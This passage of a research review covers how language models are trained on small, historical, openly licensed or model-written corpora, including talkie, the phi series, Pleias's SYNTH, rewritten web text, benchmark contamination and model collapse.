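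Gülbahar and colleagues changed the model instead. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. Their recursive version applies one layer up to 24 times, which adds computation for each token without adding parameters that the model could use for memorising. Its average score on BLiMP, LAMBADA and a test of knowledge about the properties of things was 45.8 percent with 10 million words of training text, compared with 45.1 for the best standard model. With 100 million words, the scores were 63.9 and 63.5, although the recursive model had a third as many parameters. These gains are small compared with the 18 points that ten times as much text added on the same tests.

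### A corpus that stops in 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, or 20 tokens per parameter. The text comes from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, and the cutoff is the date up to which works had entered the public domain in the United States. The corpus is more than a thousand times larger than BabyLM's or the 200 million tokens that Kim and colleagues started from, so talkie is probably the best test so far of what a model can learn from a large but bounded body of human writing.

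Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same design and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a cleaned collection of modern web pages, so the comparison tests the kind of text rather than the amount. Talkie did worse on average than the FineWeb model. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. For training, old books seem to differ from web text mainly in the subjects they cover.

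Part of the remaining gap may come from transcription errors. Every document in the corpus existed only on paper, and the software that converts scanned pages to text makes many mistakes. In a controlled experiment using the same amount of computation, models trained on machine transcriptions achieved only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Cleaning the text with simple rules raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would ruin the talkie experiment. A newly written corpus would not need transcription, so talkie's performance probably understates how capable a model trained on well-prepared human text of this size could be.

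Levine and colleagues used programming to test whether a model can learn something its corpus never mentions. They gave pairs of old-text and web-trained models short problems in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, with a few finished programs as examples and 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models solved far fewer, although they improved slowly with size. Their correct answers were all either single lines or small changes to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but a developer who wants a model that can program will have to include programs in the corpus.

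Keeping text from after 1930 out of the training data was also difficult. Levine and colleagues measured the probability talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. As expected, the probabilities were lower for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. But talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. An automatic filter for anachronisms missed enough of them that talkie also learned about parts of the Second World War. A date is a much simpler criterion than harmfulness, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control what is in 260 billion tokens.

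Training talkie to hold a conversation introduced more modern influence. The developers built their first examples from period sources such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. These were not enough, so they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this process gave talkie some modern habits, and an earlier, smaller version answered in lists, like a web article, after such training. They hope a later base model will be good enough to act as the judge itself.

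Talkie also acquired the prejudices of its sources. Its developers warn that it reflects the values of its texts and can produce offensive output. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (July 2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reported an analysis by the researchers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack, which found serious methodological and historical distortions. The headline calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist. Human selection improves a corpus only according to the values of the people selecting, and the editors and publishers who selected most of Talkie's text applied the standards of their own time.

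Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be useful but far less capable than current systems.

Openly licensed text is available in similar amounts, without the cutoff. Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, contains about 2 trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, including many scanned books and newspapers. Pleias has trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on it, which are too small to show much about current assistants. The Common Pile, a similar English collection, allows a clearer comparison with web-trained models. Its creators trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, and found them competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size,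 which were trained on similar amounts of mostly web text. At that scale, restricting the sources seems to reduce capability only slightly.

### How much of the gap is left

If the multiple of 5.17 applied in full to the largest BabyLM corpus, its 133 million tokens would be equivalent to about 690 million, and Olmo 3's corpus would still be 8,500 times larger. Even with a method ten times better than any Kim and colleagues found, Olmo 3's corpus would be several hundred times larger.

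The outlook is better for a corpus of 30 billion tokens, the size of phi-1.5's. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, using the text 5.17 times as efficiently would cut the penalty for having too little of it from 0.48 to 0.30. That closes about half the gap with Olmo 3's corpus, for which the penalty is 0.11. This assumes, however, that a method tested on 200 million tokens works equally well on 150 times as many. Kim and colleagues predict from their curves that the advantage persists as corpora grow, but they haven't tested this at 30 billion tokens. The full gain would also take an enormous amount of computation, because it requires very large ensembles of very large models.

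Developers with web-scale corpora can use the same methods. Kim and colleagues started this work because pretraining computation grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by 3 percent, so they expect the largest developers to run short of text too. If those developers also adopt stronger weight decay and ensembles, models trained on small corpora will improve but may not catch up. These methods help a model learn more from each sentence, but they cannot supply facts that the text leaves out.

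## How capable are models trained on textbooks and exercises written by other models?

Developers can also get more capability from a small corpus by having a language model write it as teaching material. Since 2023, Microsoft and the French company Pleias have trained small models on stories, textbooks and exercises that other models wrote. Some of these small models match web-trained models about five times their size on school-style problems. But they recall fewer facts, and part of their advantage comes from training exercises that closely resemble the tests. Microsoft excluded web prose from one model's training data, then resumed using it within months.

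### Stories for a three-year-old

Small models trained on web text write badly. For example, a GPT-2 model with about 125 million parameters rarely stays coherent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, suspected that the problem was the breadth of the web rather than the difficulty of English, since a tiny model has to spread its capacity over so many facts and subjects. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words a three-year-old would understand, then trained models of roughly 1 to 80 million parameters on those stories.

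When Eldan and Li asked models for stories without further instructions, the models kept writing the same ones. So they compiled a list of about 1,500 basic words and used software to pick a verb, a noun and an adjective at random for each story. The prompt required the model to use all three words, and often included another requirement, such as a plot twist or an unhappy ending. One prompt with the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" produced a story about a girl whose roof falls in on her decorations.

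To test the models, Eldan and Li gave them about 50 unfinished stories and had GPT-4 grade the endings out of 10. Their larger models got more than 8 for grammar and about 9 for consistency with the beginning. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters got 6.4 and 6.0. The smallest models and those with a single layer struggled. In one test, Alice and Jack meet a girl called Jane who asks their names, and a one-layer model had Jack reply that he was Jane.

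The test favors models trained only on children's stories, and GPT-4 was grading imitations of its own writing. But the result suggests that a model needs very few parameters to write coherent English if its corpus contains little besides such stories.

### Python textbooks and exercises

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to programming. Much of the public code they looked at would have taught a student very little because it consisted of settings, or of fragments that made no sense without other files. They assembled about 7 billion tokens of clear, balanced explanatory text to train phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters.

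Most of the training data was existing code. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a beginner, and a classifier trained on those ratings then picked the best 6 billion tokens from 35 billion. GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks, with the topic and intended reader varied to avoid repetition. It also wrote 180 million tokens of exercises, each describing a small function and then giving its code.

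Training on the exercises raised scores by far more than filtering the code or adding the textbooks did. The main test was HumanEval, 164 problems in which a model reads a description of a function and must write code that passes checks. A model with 350 million parameters scored 12 percent after training on unfiltered code and 18 percent after training on filtered code. Adding the textbooks raised its score to 20 percent, and a final round of training on the exercises raised it to 45 percent. The full-size model went from 29 to 51 percent when it trained on the exercises. StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, scored 34 percent.

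Gunasekar and colleagues also give examples of phi-1 using graphics libraries better after training on the exercises, which hardly cover those libraries. They think the exercises helped the model organise what it had learned in pretraining. That would fit with LIMA, where a thousand examples seemed to bring out abilities the base model already had. But the graphics evidence is a handful of chosen examples, and HumanEval tests the model in exactly the same format as the exercises.

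### Practising for the exam

Outright copying doesn't explain phi-1's score. Gunasekar and colleagues found four HumanEval problems that shared a run of 13 words with an exercise, and all four matches were coincidences. They then searched for similar code, comparing its meaning (as represented by another model) and its grammatical structure. By their strictest definition, 71 of the 164 problems had a close match among the 880,000 exercises. They removed the matching exercises and trained phi-1 on the rest.

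| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 without the matching exercises | StarCoder, with a helpful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a close match in the exercises | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| Without one | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder comes from problems that have a close match in its exercises. On the rest it did slightly worse. Looser definitions of similarity give much the same picture, with the two models about two points apart or less on the unmatched problems. Under the loosest definition, the researchers had to discard 40 percent of the exercises. The retrained phi-1 then solved 74 problems, compared with 83 for the original and 68 for StarCoder.

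Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain phi-1's performance. They are probably right if contamination means that answers leaked into the training text. But a model that has practised writing short, self-contained functions 880,000 times will do better on a test of such functions than at programming in general. Removing exercises that resemble particular test questions can't fix this, because the remaining exercises are still of the same kind as the test.

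Gunasekar and colleagues also had a separate team, which had not seen the exercises, write 50 deliberately unusual problems. GPT-4 graded the answers, giving phi-1 52 percent and StarCoder 51 percent. The paper describes phi-1's score as significantly higher, but a one-point difference on 50 problems is too small to show that either model is better. On HumanEval, phi-1 had led StarCoder by 17 points.

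Phi-1's tie with StarCoder is still impressive because StarCoder has twelve times as many parameters and trained on more than a hundred times as much text, although StarCoder had to learn many programming languages and phi-1 only had to learn Python. The exercises clearly taught phi-1 something general, because before training on them it scored only 37 percent on the unusual problems. Its developers list other weaknesses, including poor knowledge of less common software packages and a tendency to fail when a request contains grammatical mistakes.

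### phi-1.5, with and without the web

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), Li, Bubeck and colleagues moved from programming to common sense and general knowledge. They chose 20,000 topics, covering science, daily activities and how people understand each other's thoughts, and had language models write about 20 billion tokens of textbook-style material on them. They included samples of web text in the prompts to make the results more varied. Adding phi-1's 7 billion tokens brought the corpus to just under 30 billion.

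phi-1.5 has the same design as phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters. It trained on 150 billion tokens, or about five passes over the corpus, which took 1,500 hours of computing on a single chip. Llama 7B took more than 80,000. The corpus contained no ordinary web pages, but a fifth of it was still code that people had written.

Li and colleagues trained two more models of the same size to see what web text contributes. The web-only model used 95 billion tokens of filtered web pages and code, with no synthetic text. The mixed model drew 40 percent of its training text from the web, 40 percent from the new synthetic material and 20 percent from phi-1's Python corpus. The table also includes Llama 2 7B, which is more than five times as large.

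| Test | Task | phi-1.5 (synthetic) | Web only | Mixed | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | work out which of two things a sentence refers to | 73.4% | 60.4% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | school science, multiple choice | 44.4% | 32.9% | 44.9% | 43.4% |
| MMLU | exam questions in dozens of subjects | 37.6% | 30.9% | 37.9% | 45.3% |
| HellaSwag | choose the likeliest continuation of a passage | 47.6% | 47.8% | 48.4% | 57.1% |
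| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | 40.2% | under 3% | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| HumanEval | short Python functions | 34.1% | 17.2% | 41.4% | 12.8% |

Synthetic text helped most with questions that look like textbook exercises and contain nearly everything needed to answer them. phi-1.5 beat the web-only model by 13 points on WinoGrande and by 17 on HumanEval. It could solve many arithmetic problems by writing a short program, while the web-only model could solve hardly any. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent, phi-1.5 led by about 7 points but was still well behind Llama 2. It did no better than the web-only model on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues say depends more on memorised knowledge.

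Adding web text to the synthetic text raised the four multiple-choice scores by less than a point each, too little to mean much. It seems to have helped more with arithmetic and programming, but the mixed model also trained on 300 billion tokens, twice as many as phi-1.5. A fifth of each model's training text came from phi-1's Python corpus, so the mixed model trained on about 60 billion tokens of it and phi-1.5 on only 30 billion. The extra Python training could easily account for the 12 additional HumanEval problems the mixed model solved.

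The comparison with the web-only model has a similar flaw. That model trained on code but never on phi-1's exercises, so some of phi-1.5's lead on HumanEval comes from training on exercises that resemble the test. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the pruning experiment for their new material. They say they chose topics strategically, based on gaps in the model's knowledge, but don't explain how they found the gaps. If they used these same benchmarks to find them, the scores would partly measure how well the new material prepared the model for those tests.

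Even with these reservations, phi-1.5 is probably the best evidence from this period that a small, deliberately written corpus can produce a capable model. It could reason through simple problems and follow basic instructions, which put it far ahead of any model in the BabyLM competition, though it was trained on a much larger corpus.

### Why Microsoft went back to the web

phi-2, released later in 2023, has 2.7 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, counting repeats, of synthetic text and selected web pages. In the announcement, Microsoft Research's *Phi-2*, the developers acknowledge that public tests may leak into training data. They add that phi-2 also outperformed its rivals on average on Microsoft's internal tests, but outsiders can't check those. They also say phi-2 beat Llama 2 70B at both mathematics and coding, but in their own table Llama is ahead in mathematics,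 by 64.1 to 61.1.

By 2024 the corpus was no longer small. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft trained phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on 3.3 trillion tokens. The first phase used mostly web text to teach language and general knowledge. The second phase combined a more strictly filtered part of that web text with synthetic text to teach reasoning.

Microsoft also deliberately removed trivia from phi-3-mini's training data, such as the result of a particular Premier League match. Such facts might be good training data for a very large model, but they take up capacity that a small one needs for reasoning. The model's scores reflect this choice. It nearly matched GPT-3.5 on MMLU (69 percent to 71) and beat it on arithmetic word problems, but on TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64 percent to GPT-3.5's 86. Mistral 7B, which did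 worse than phi-3-mini on MMLU, scored 75 percent on TriviaQA.

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, with more than 20 passes over each source. They compared it with phi-3-medium, a model of about the same size trained on both synthetic and web text. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 points higher on a test of competition mathematics, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. The two models scored within a point of each other on MMLU. The developers also found that models trained only on synthetic text made up more facts.

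Microsoft then trained another model on text that was half rewritten web pages. The drop on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points, and the gain in mathematics grew to 8.1. This suggests that the synthetic text had left facts out, and that rewriting a page preserves some of them. Microsoft had also improved its synthetic text since phi-3, so part of the gain on exercises may come from better writing rather than from leaving out web pages.

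There are good reasons to expect synthetic text to teach reasoning better than human-written text. Abdin and colleagues give the example of a person who solves a mathematics problem, then puts the answer at the top. A model reading this from left to right has to predict the answer before it has seen the working. A language model writes one token after another, so its solutions seldom contain jumps that another model couldn't follow. Synthetic text also resembles the conversations a chatbot will have. If a fact appears only in web forums in the training data, the model may learn that it is unlikely to come up in a chat.

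Producing such text took a lot of work. The developers created 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, most of them starting from selected web pages, books or code. For each question collected from websites, a model wrote several independent answers. The developers discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or too vague if none did. Models criticised and revised their own drafts, and software ran the programs to check that they worked. Small errors in the source passages could badly damage the text written from them. Questions written by people were much more useful than synthetic ones.

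Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Of these, 40 percent were synthetic text, 15 percent were rewritten web pages, 15 percent were ordinary web pages, and the rest were code, books and academic papers. Because the synthetic text was repeated nearly 14 times during training, it accounted for about 290 billion of the roughly 3.3 trillion distinct tokens. Mixtures with more synthetic text did slightly better on average in smaller trials, but the developers kept more web text to give the model more factual knowledge.

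phi-4 also provides the best answer to the worry about contamination. Its developers tested it on American school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had finished collecting training text. It did better than other models of its size and than several much larger ones, so it can't have memorised the answers. New competition problems do resemble old ones, and phi-4 had practised on a great many. But anyone who wants a model to solve competition problems will hardly object to that.

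Gaps in the training text can still lead to weaknesses in the model. phi-4 did worse than Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size, at following detailed instructions, such as putting an answer in a particular format. Abdin and colleagues attribute this partly to synthetic text that concentrated on questions and reasoning, and expect that more text of the right kind would fix it. Factual recall is harder to fix. When asked about an invented person with a plausible name, phi-4 sometimes makes up a biography. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3 percent, compared with 39 for GPT-4o, which had helped to train it. Post-training had taught phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer, which lowers the score, but the developers still regard factual recall as a real weakness. They blame the model's size and suggest connecting it to a search engine.

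### SYNTH

The most determined attempt to do without web text came from Pleias, which announced a dataset and two small models in *SYNTH* (2025). Over two decades, Wikipedia's volunteers have compiled a list of the articles every encyclopaedia should have. Pleias used the longest version, with 50,000 entries, as almost its only source of knowledge, and had models turn the articles into questions, worked answers, conversations and stories. In the talk *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn* (2025), Pierre-Carl Langlais of Pleias says the project generated about 100 billion tokens, somewhat more than the published dataset contains. The published dataset alone has roughly a million words for every article.

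The repetition is deliberate, because a model learns a fact better when the fact appears in many different forms. In a typical case, a small model trained for the task turns a passage from an article into a question that the passage answers. A search finds related passages. Another model receives the question and these sources and writes out the reasoning that leads to the answer, as if the answer were not already known. Only the question, the reasoning and the answer go into the training data.

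For arithmetic, Pleias started with 3,000 problems and changed the numbers in them. The problems were written in a formal notation so that software could work out the correct answers. Pleias varied the creative writing with random constraints, such as a ban on the letter "e". About a fifth of the text is in languages other than English.

Pleias says that every factual statement can be traced to an encyclopaedia article, which makes the statements checkable but doesn't show that anyone has checked them. Some of the text went through formal checks or was graded by another model, and Pleias found that discarding bad reasoning improved the results even though it left less text. A teacher model can still misstate its source or add things from its own training that the source doesn't mention.

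Pleias trained both models, Baguettotron and Monad, on fewer than 200 billion tokens, which it says is 10 to 50 times less than comparable models use. It reports that Baguettotron, with 321 million parameters, did best among models of its size on MMLU, GSM8K and HotPotQA (which requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles). Baguettotron beat chance on MMLU after fewer than 10 billion tokens. Monad has only 56 million parameters and took less than six hours to train on 16 chips. Pleias says only that Monad beats chance on the same three tests, which is a low bar but still remarkable for a model about half the size of the smallest GPT-2.

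The exercises resemble tests by design. *SYNTH* justifies this by noting that MMLU, GSM8K and similar benchmarks are themselves based on collections of school exercises. A model trained almost entirely on such exercises should therefore do well on these benchmarks, and its scores are weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of task. Pleias also tested how much the models had memorised, using questions it had generated from the same articles they had studied. This is a reasonable way to measure memory, but not to compare the models with others that never studied those articles.

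Other researchers can at least look for overlap, because Pleias has published the data and the models, but it has not published everything needed to repeat the training. In early 2026, the European Open Source AI Index's entry for *Baguettotron* listed no training code, preprint or peer-reviewed paper.

Pleias left programming out of SYNTH because the extra infrastructure would have delayed the release, so its models are presumably no better at programming than talkie. Pleias also doubts that fully synthetic training can yet produce anything like a home-made GPT-5. It sees more promise in small models that organise a company's documents before a larger model reads them. Langlais said in December 2025 that Pleias was applying the same methods to fields such as healthcare and insurance, where good text exists but is scarce or restricted.

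### What has come since

Microsoft has continued the phi series by building on phi-4 rather than returning to a small corpus. The Decoder reports that Phi-4-reasoning was trained on solutions written by OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. A later version, which also handles images, was trained on about 200 billion tokens of text and pictures, according to VentureBeat. That is small for such a model, but it presumably comes on top of the trillions of tokens used to train phi-4. In November 2026, Microsoft replaced Phi-4-mini as the built-in model of its Edge browser. *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the replacement is smaller and faster, and that Microsoft considers it about as good at everyday tasks.

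*Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) finds that textbooks written by models make better training text when they are organised as whole books. The study uses them for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, so they add to what a model has already learned from a general corpus instead of replacing that corpus.

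## Can written text replace the web as models grow?

The phi models differed from the web-trained models they were compared with in size, design and training time as well as in text, so we can't tell from their scores how much the text contributed. Since 2025, several groups have trained sets of models that differ only in their corpus. Adding rewritten web pages to ordinary ones makes training much faster. But on general text, a corpus written entirely by models has not matched a mixture that includes real web pages, and text that models invent from scratch does worst.

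### A thousand small models

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their web text was an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model of 7 billion parameters used these pages to produce three kinds of synthetic text. It rewrote pages as clear articles in the style of Wikipedia, turned pages into lists of questions and answers, and wrote textbooks. For each textbook, it drafted a ten-chapter outline from a web page, then wrote the chapters from the outline alone. The researchers tested each kind on its own and in mixtures where it made up a third or two thirds of the text.

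They measured loss on 15 collections of English prose, from patents to film subtitles. For billion-parameter models, they fitted a curve of the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' law, with model size held fixed. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within half a percent. In a separate search, they tried ten proportions of each kind of text to find the best.

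| Synthetic text | On its own, compared with web text | Best share of a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten as articles | about the same | about 30% |
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | about the same | 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% |
| Invented textbooks | clearly worse | under 5% in small runs, higher in large ones |

When rewritten text made up a third of the mixture, models reached the same loss as models trained only on web text 5 to 10 times faster, at least in the longer runs. Making a third of the mixture textbooks also helped once training passed about 20 billion tokens, but two thirds made the model worse than web text alone. Training only on textbooks did worse even than training on unfiltered web pages, a weak baseline that hardly any developer would use.

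Larger models also seem to tolerate less synthetic text. When Kang and colleagues fixed the corpus at 50 billion tokens and extended their curves to bigger models, the curves predicted that models trained only on rewritten pages would fall behind web-trained ones, and that adding textbooks would help less. These are long extrapolations from models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, and they don't all agree. A joint fit over model size and amount of text predicts a lower eventual loss for models trained only on textbooks than for those trained on web text, which is hard to reconcile with how badly the textbook-only models did in practice.

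Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, made the share of rewritten text part of the scaling law itself:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E(R) + F(R,D,T)$$

N and D are again the number of parameters and tokens, and R is the fraction of tokens that are rewrites. The unavoidable loss E was a constant in the original law, but here it depends on R, so the mixture affects the lowest loss a model could ever reach. F is a penalty for repeating real text when only T tokens of it exist. The researchers also count the compute used for rewriting. Training on a token takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter of the new model, and rewriting one takes about four for each parameter of the rewriter.

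On general text, the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10 percent at the smallest budget to 32 percent at one more than 3,000 times larger, partly because a small rewriter uses less of the budget as the trained model grows. At the largest budget, the researchers trained models with 22 billion parameters on 0, 32, 50 and 100 percent rewritten text, and 32 percent did best, as their formula had predicted. The formula also predicts that the best share for general text will stay at about 32 percent. For mathematics and programming, the best share rises to 100 percent.

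### Rewriting good pages

The strongest results for rewriting come from researchers at DatologyAI, which sells their method, BeyondWeb, as part of a data-curation service. BeyondWeb rewrites selected web pages in many formats and styles. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) compares it with RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web corpus, and with two public synthetic datasets mixed with RedPajama. Nemotron-CC's synthetic part consists of rewritten pages, while Cosmopedia consists of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a model wrote from a list of topics. The table gives average accuracy on 14 tests, in percent. The smallest models were trained on a trillion tokens and the others on 180 billion.

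| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| RedPajama and Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| RedPajama and Nemotron-CC | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The largest BeyondWeb model needed only 23 billion tokens to match the performance of a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a 7.7-fold speed-up. The speed-up over Nemotron-CC was 2.7-fold. The 3-billion-parameter BeyondWeb model also beat the 8-billion-parameter Cosmopedia model.

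The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cosmopedia, which has only 27 billion tokens, so the models in the trillion-token runs must have trained on it about 15 times. BeyondWeb also started from better pages than those in RedPajama, so its lead reflects the choice of pages as well as the rewriting.

Smaller experiments at the same company separate these causes. Maini and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, half of them from good web pages, and varied the other half. Repeating the same pages gave an average score of 45.5 percent. Using Cosmopedia instead raised it to 47.1, but plain summaries of the pages did nearly as well, at 46.7. A large model wrote Cosmopedia from carefully chosen topics, while a smaller model wrote the summaries from a prompt that asked for little more than a summary. Much of the benefit of invented textbooks may therefore come from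 packing information more densely, which rewriting can also do. Fuller rewrites of the same pages gave 49.2, and BeyondWeb gave 50.4. Rewriting poor pages gave 48.6, so rewriting good pages already in the training data was slightly better than adding new material of lower quality.

Niklaus and colleagues at Hugging Face, who built the free FinePhrase dataset, reached similar conclusions. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests. The model trained on DCLM, a well-filtered web corpus, scored 13.8. A selection of educational web pages produced a score of 11.8, Cosmopedia 10.3 and SYNTH 10.0. When the researchers mixed rewritten pages half and half with educational ones, the format of the rewriting mattered most. Pages rewritten as mathematics problems produced a score of 15.3, tables 14.8, question lists 14.5, tutorials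 14.3 and Wikipedia-style articles only 13.1.

Increasing the rewriter's size beyond a billion parameters made little difference, even when the model trained on its text had 6.2 billion. A mixture of good pages and rewritten bad ones scored 13.0, better than good pages alone.

Training only on the rewrites lowered the score for all four formats, by 0.1 points for mathematics problems and 2 points for tutorials. Most of the loss was on everyday judgements, such as which continuation of a passage is most likely. But Niklaus and colleagues still got their best results with 60 to 80 percent synthetic text, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The findings probably differ because Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary prose, which it learns best from ordinary prose, while Niklaus and colleagues measured how well it answers test questions. Rewriting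 pages as tables, each followed by a question, raised scores on one reading-comprehension test by nearly 19 points. The researchers warn that some of this gain comes from practising the test's format.

### Choosing text by its licence

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, selected text mainly by whether its licence allowed reuse. Their corpus of 211 billion tokens combines public-domain and openly licensed writing, government documents and code with a large amount of synthetic exercises and worked reasoning. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on it for 300 billion tokens, including repeats. The model's average score on ten common tests clearly beat those of models trained on Common Corpus and the Common Pile, and came close to those of models trained on the best filtered web corpora. It scored 53 percent on arithmetic word problems, while models trained on web corpora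 scored 2 or 3 percent.

The exercises explain nearly all of that lead. In a shorter experiment, removing them cut the arithmetic score from 47 percent to 3, while removing the web pages cut it only to 41. But the exercises include the practice questions published alongside that test. Nguyen and colleagues checked that their scores held up after they removed overlapping test questions, so the model wasn't repeating memorised answers. It had still practised the same kind of problem many times, as phi-1 had with Python functions. The result is good news for anyone who wants to avoid copyrighted text, but the corpus still includes web pages with suitable licences and rewritten versions of others.

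### Why invented text falls behind

Working from an existing page keeps a rewriter's output varied and limits how much it can get wrong. In one example from Kang and colleagues, an article rewritten from an advertisement for a car part keeps the claim that the part has 35 percent more cooling area than any competitor. An example of a textbook outline, based on a page about a baseball team's spring training, wrongly lists the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's two training fields. The model then writes the chapters from the outline, so it can't use the original page to correct the mistake. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes, as in the question-and-answer version of the advertisement, where the stock part has "100% more cooling area than the stock unit".

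Repetition is a more general problem, which Eldan and Li also found in their children's stories. Niklaus and colleagues asked two small models to turn web pages into mathematics problems. Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly, but in a larger sample more than three quarters of its documents opened with the same word. SmolLM2 completed its solutions only 68 percent of the time, yet its messier and more varied output was better training text. Maini and colleagues found that datasets in a single style helped at first but then stopped helping, and that the effect grew with longer training.

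Rare facts are the hardest part of the web to replace. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on SYNTH from Pleias, tests one of the company's models on subjects outside the encyclopaedia articles behind its corpus. The model declined to answer on about 67 percent of these subjects, and the accuracy of the claims it made fell from 82 percent to 62 percent. A web-trained model of similar running cost declined on only 7 percent and was 81 percent accurate. The same paper reports that SYNTH beats Wikipedia and a collection of educational PDFs by 11 to 17 points when models train equally long on each. So models learn efficiently from the corpus within the subjects it covers. A developer can add more subjects, but only ones that somebody has thought of.

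### When models learn from models

These losses could get worse if each model wrote the training text for the next, a problem researchers call model collapse. Suppose one document in a million mentions some fact, and a model writes a million new documents, each with the same one-in-a-million chance of mentioning it. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them does. In that case, the next model can't learn the fact, and every later generation will lack it too. *RePro* (2025) cites work that explains collapse as this loss of rare knowledge.

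*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simplified setting where each generation is a bell curve fitted to samples from the one before and no real data remain. The expected damage, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (nothing in common with the original), is at least

$$1 - e^{-T^{2}d/(128\pi n)}$$

T is the number of generations, n is the number of samples and d measures how complicated the data are. With plenty of samples, this minimum is close to zero for a single generation, but it rises quickly over many generations. Keeping even 1 percent of real data changes the outcome.

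Other theoretical work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent of synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. In experiments with real language models, Kang and colleagues found instead that loss fell when a third of the training text was rewritten, and they point out that the theory rests on much simpler systems, such as regressions. But their synthetic textbooks did behave roughly as the theory predicts, so the risk seems to depend on the kind of text the model writes.

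*SynthSentry* (2026) lists the known remedies for collapse. Developers can add synthetic text to real text instead of replacing it, or discard faulty output when they can check it, as with programs and arithmetic. These remedies assume that the developer controls the process, as anyone commissioning a corpus from a teacher model does. Such a corpus is also usually only one generation removed from human writing. Collapse would become a serious worry if a developer used each clean model to write the corpus for its successor without adding human text.

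### The web at second hand

A model trained on a small synthetic corpus may still depend on the web, because the corpus can pass on what the teacher model learned there. Roberts and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of this. They used SmolLM2 to rewrite educational web pages, and SmolLM2 had also trained on large collections of mathematics and code. In the largest runs, replacing the pages entirely with rewrites cut the loss on programming tests by about half, from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte, and on mathematics from 1.33 to 0.80. The researchers conclude that the new model was learning these subjects indirectly, through the rewriter. This is also why the best share of rewritten text for these subjects was 100 percent.

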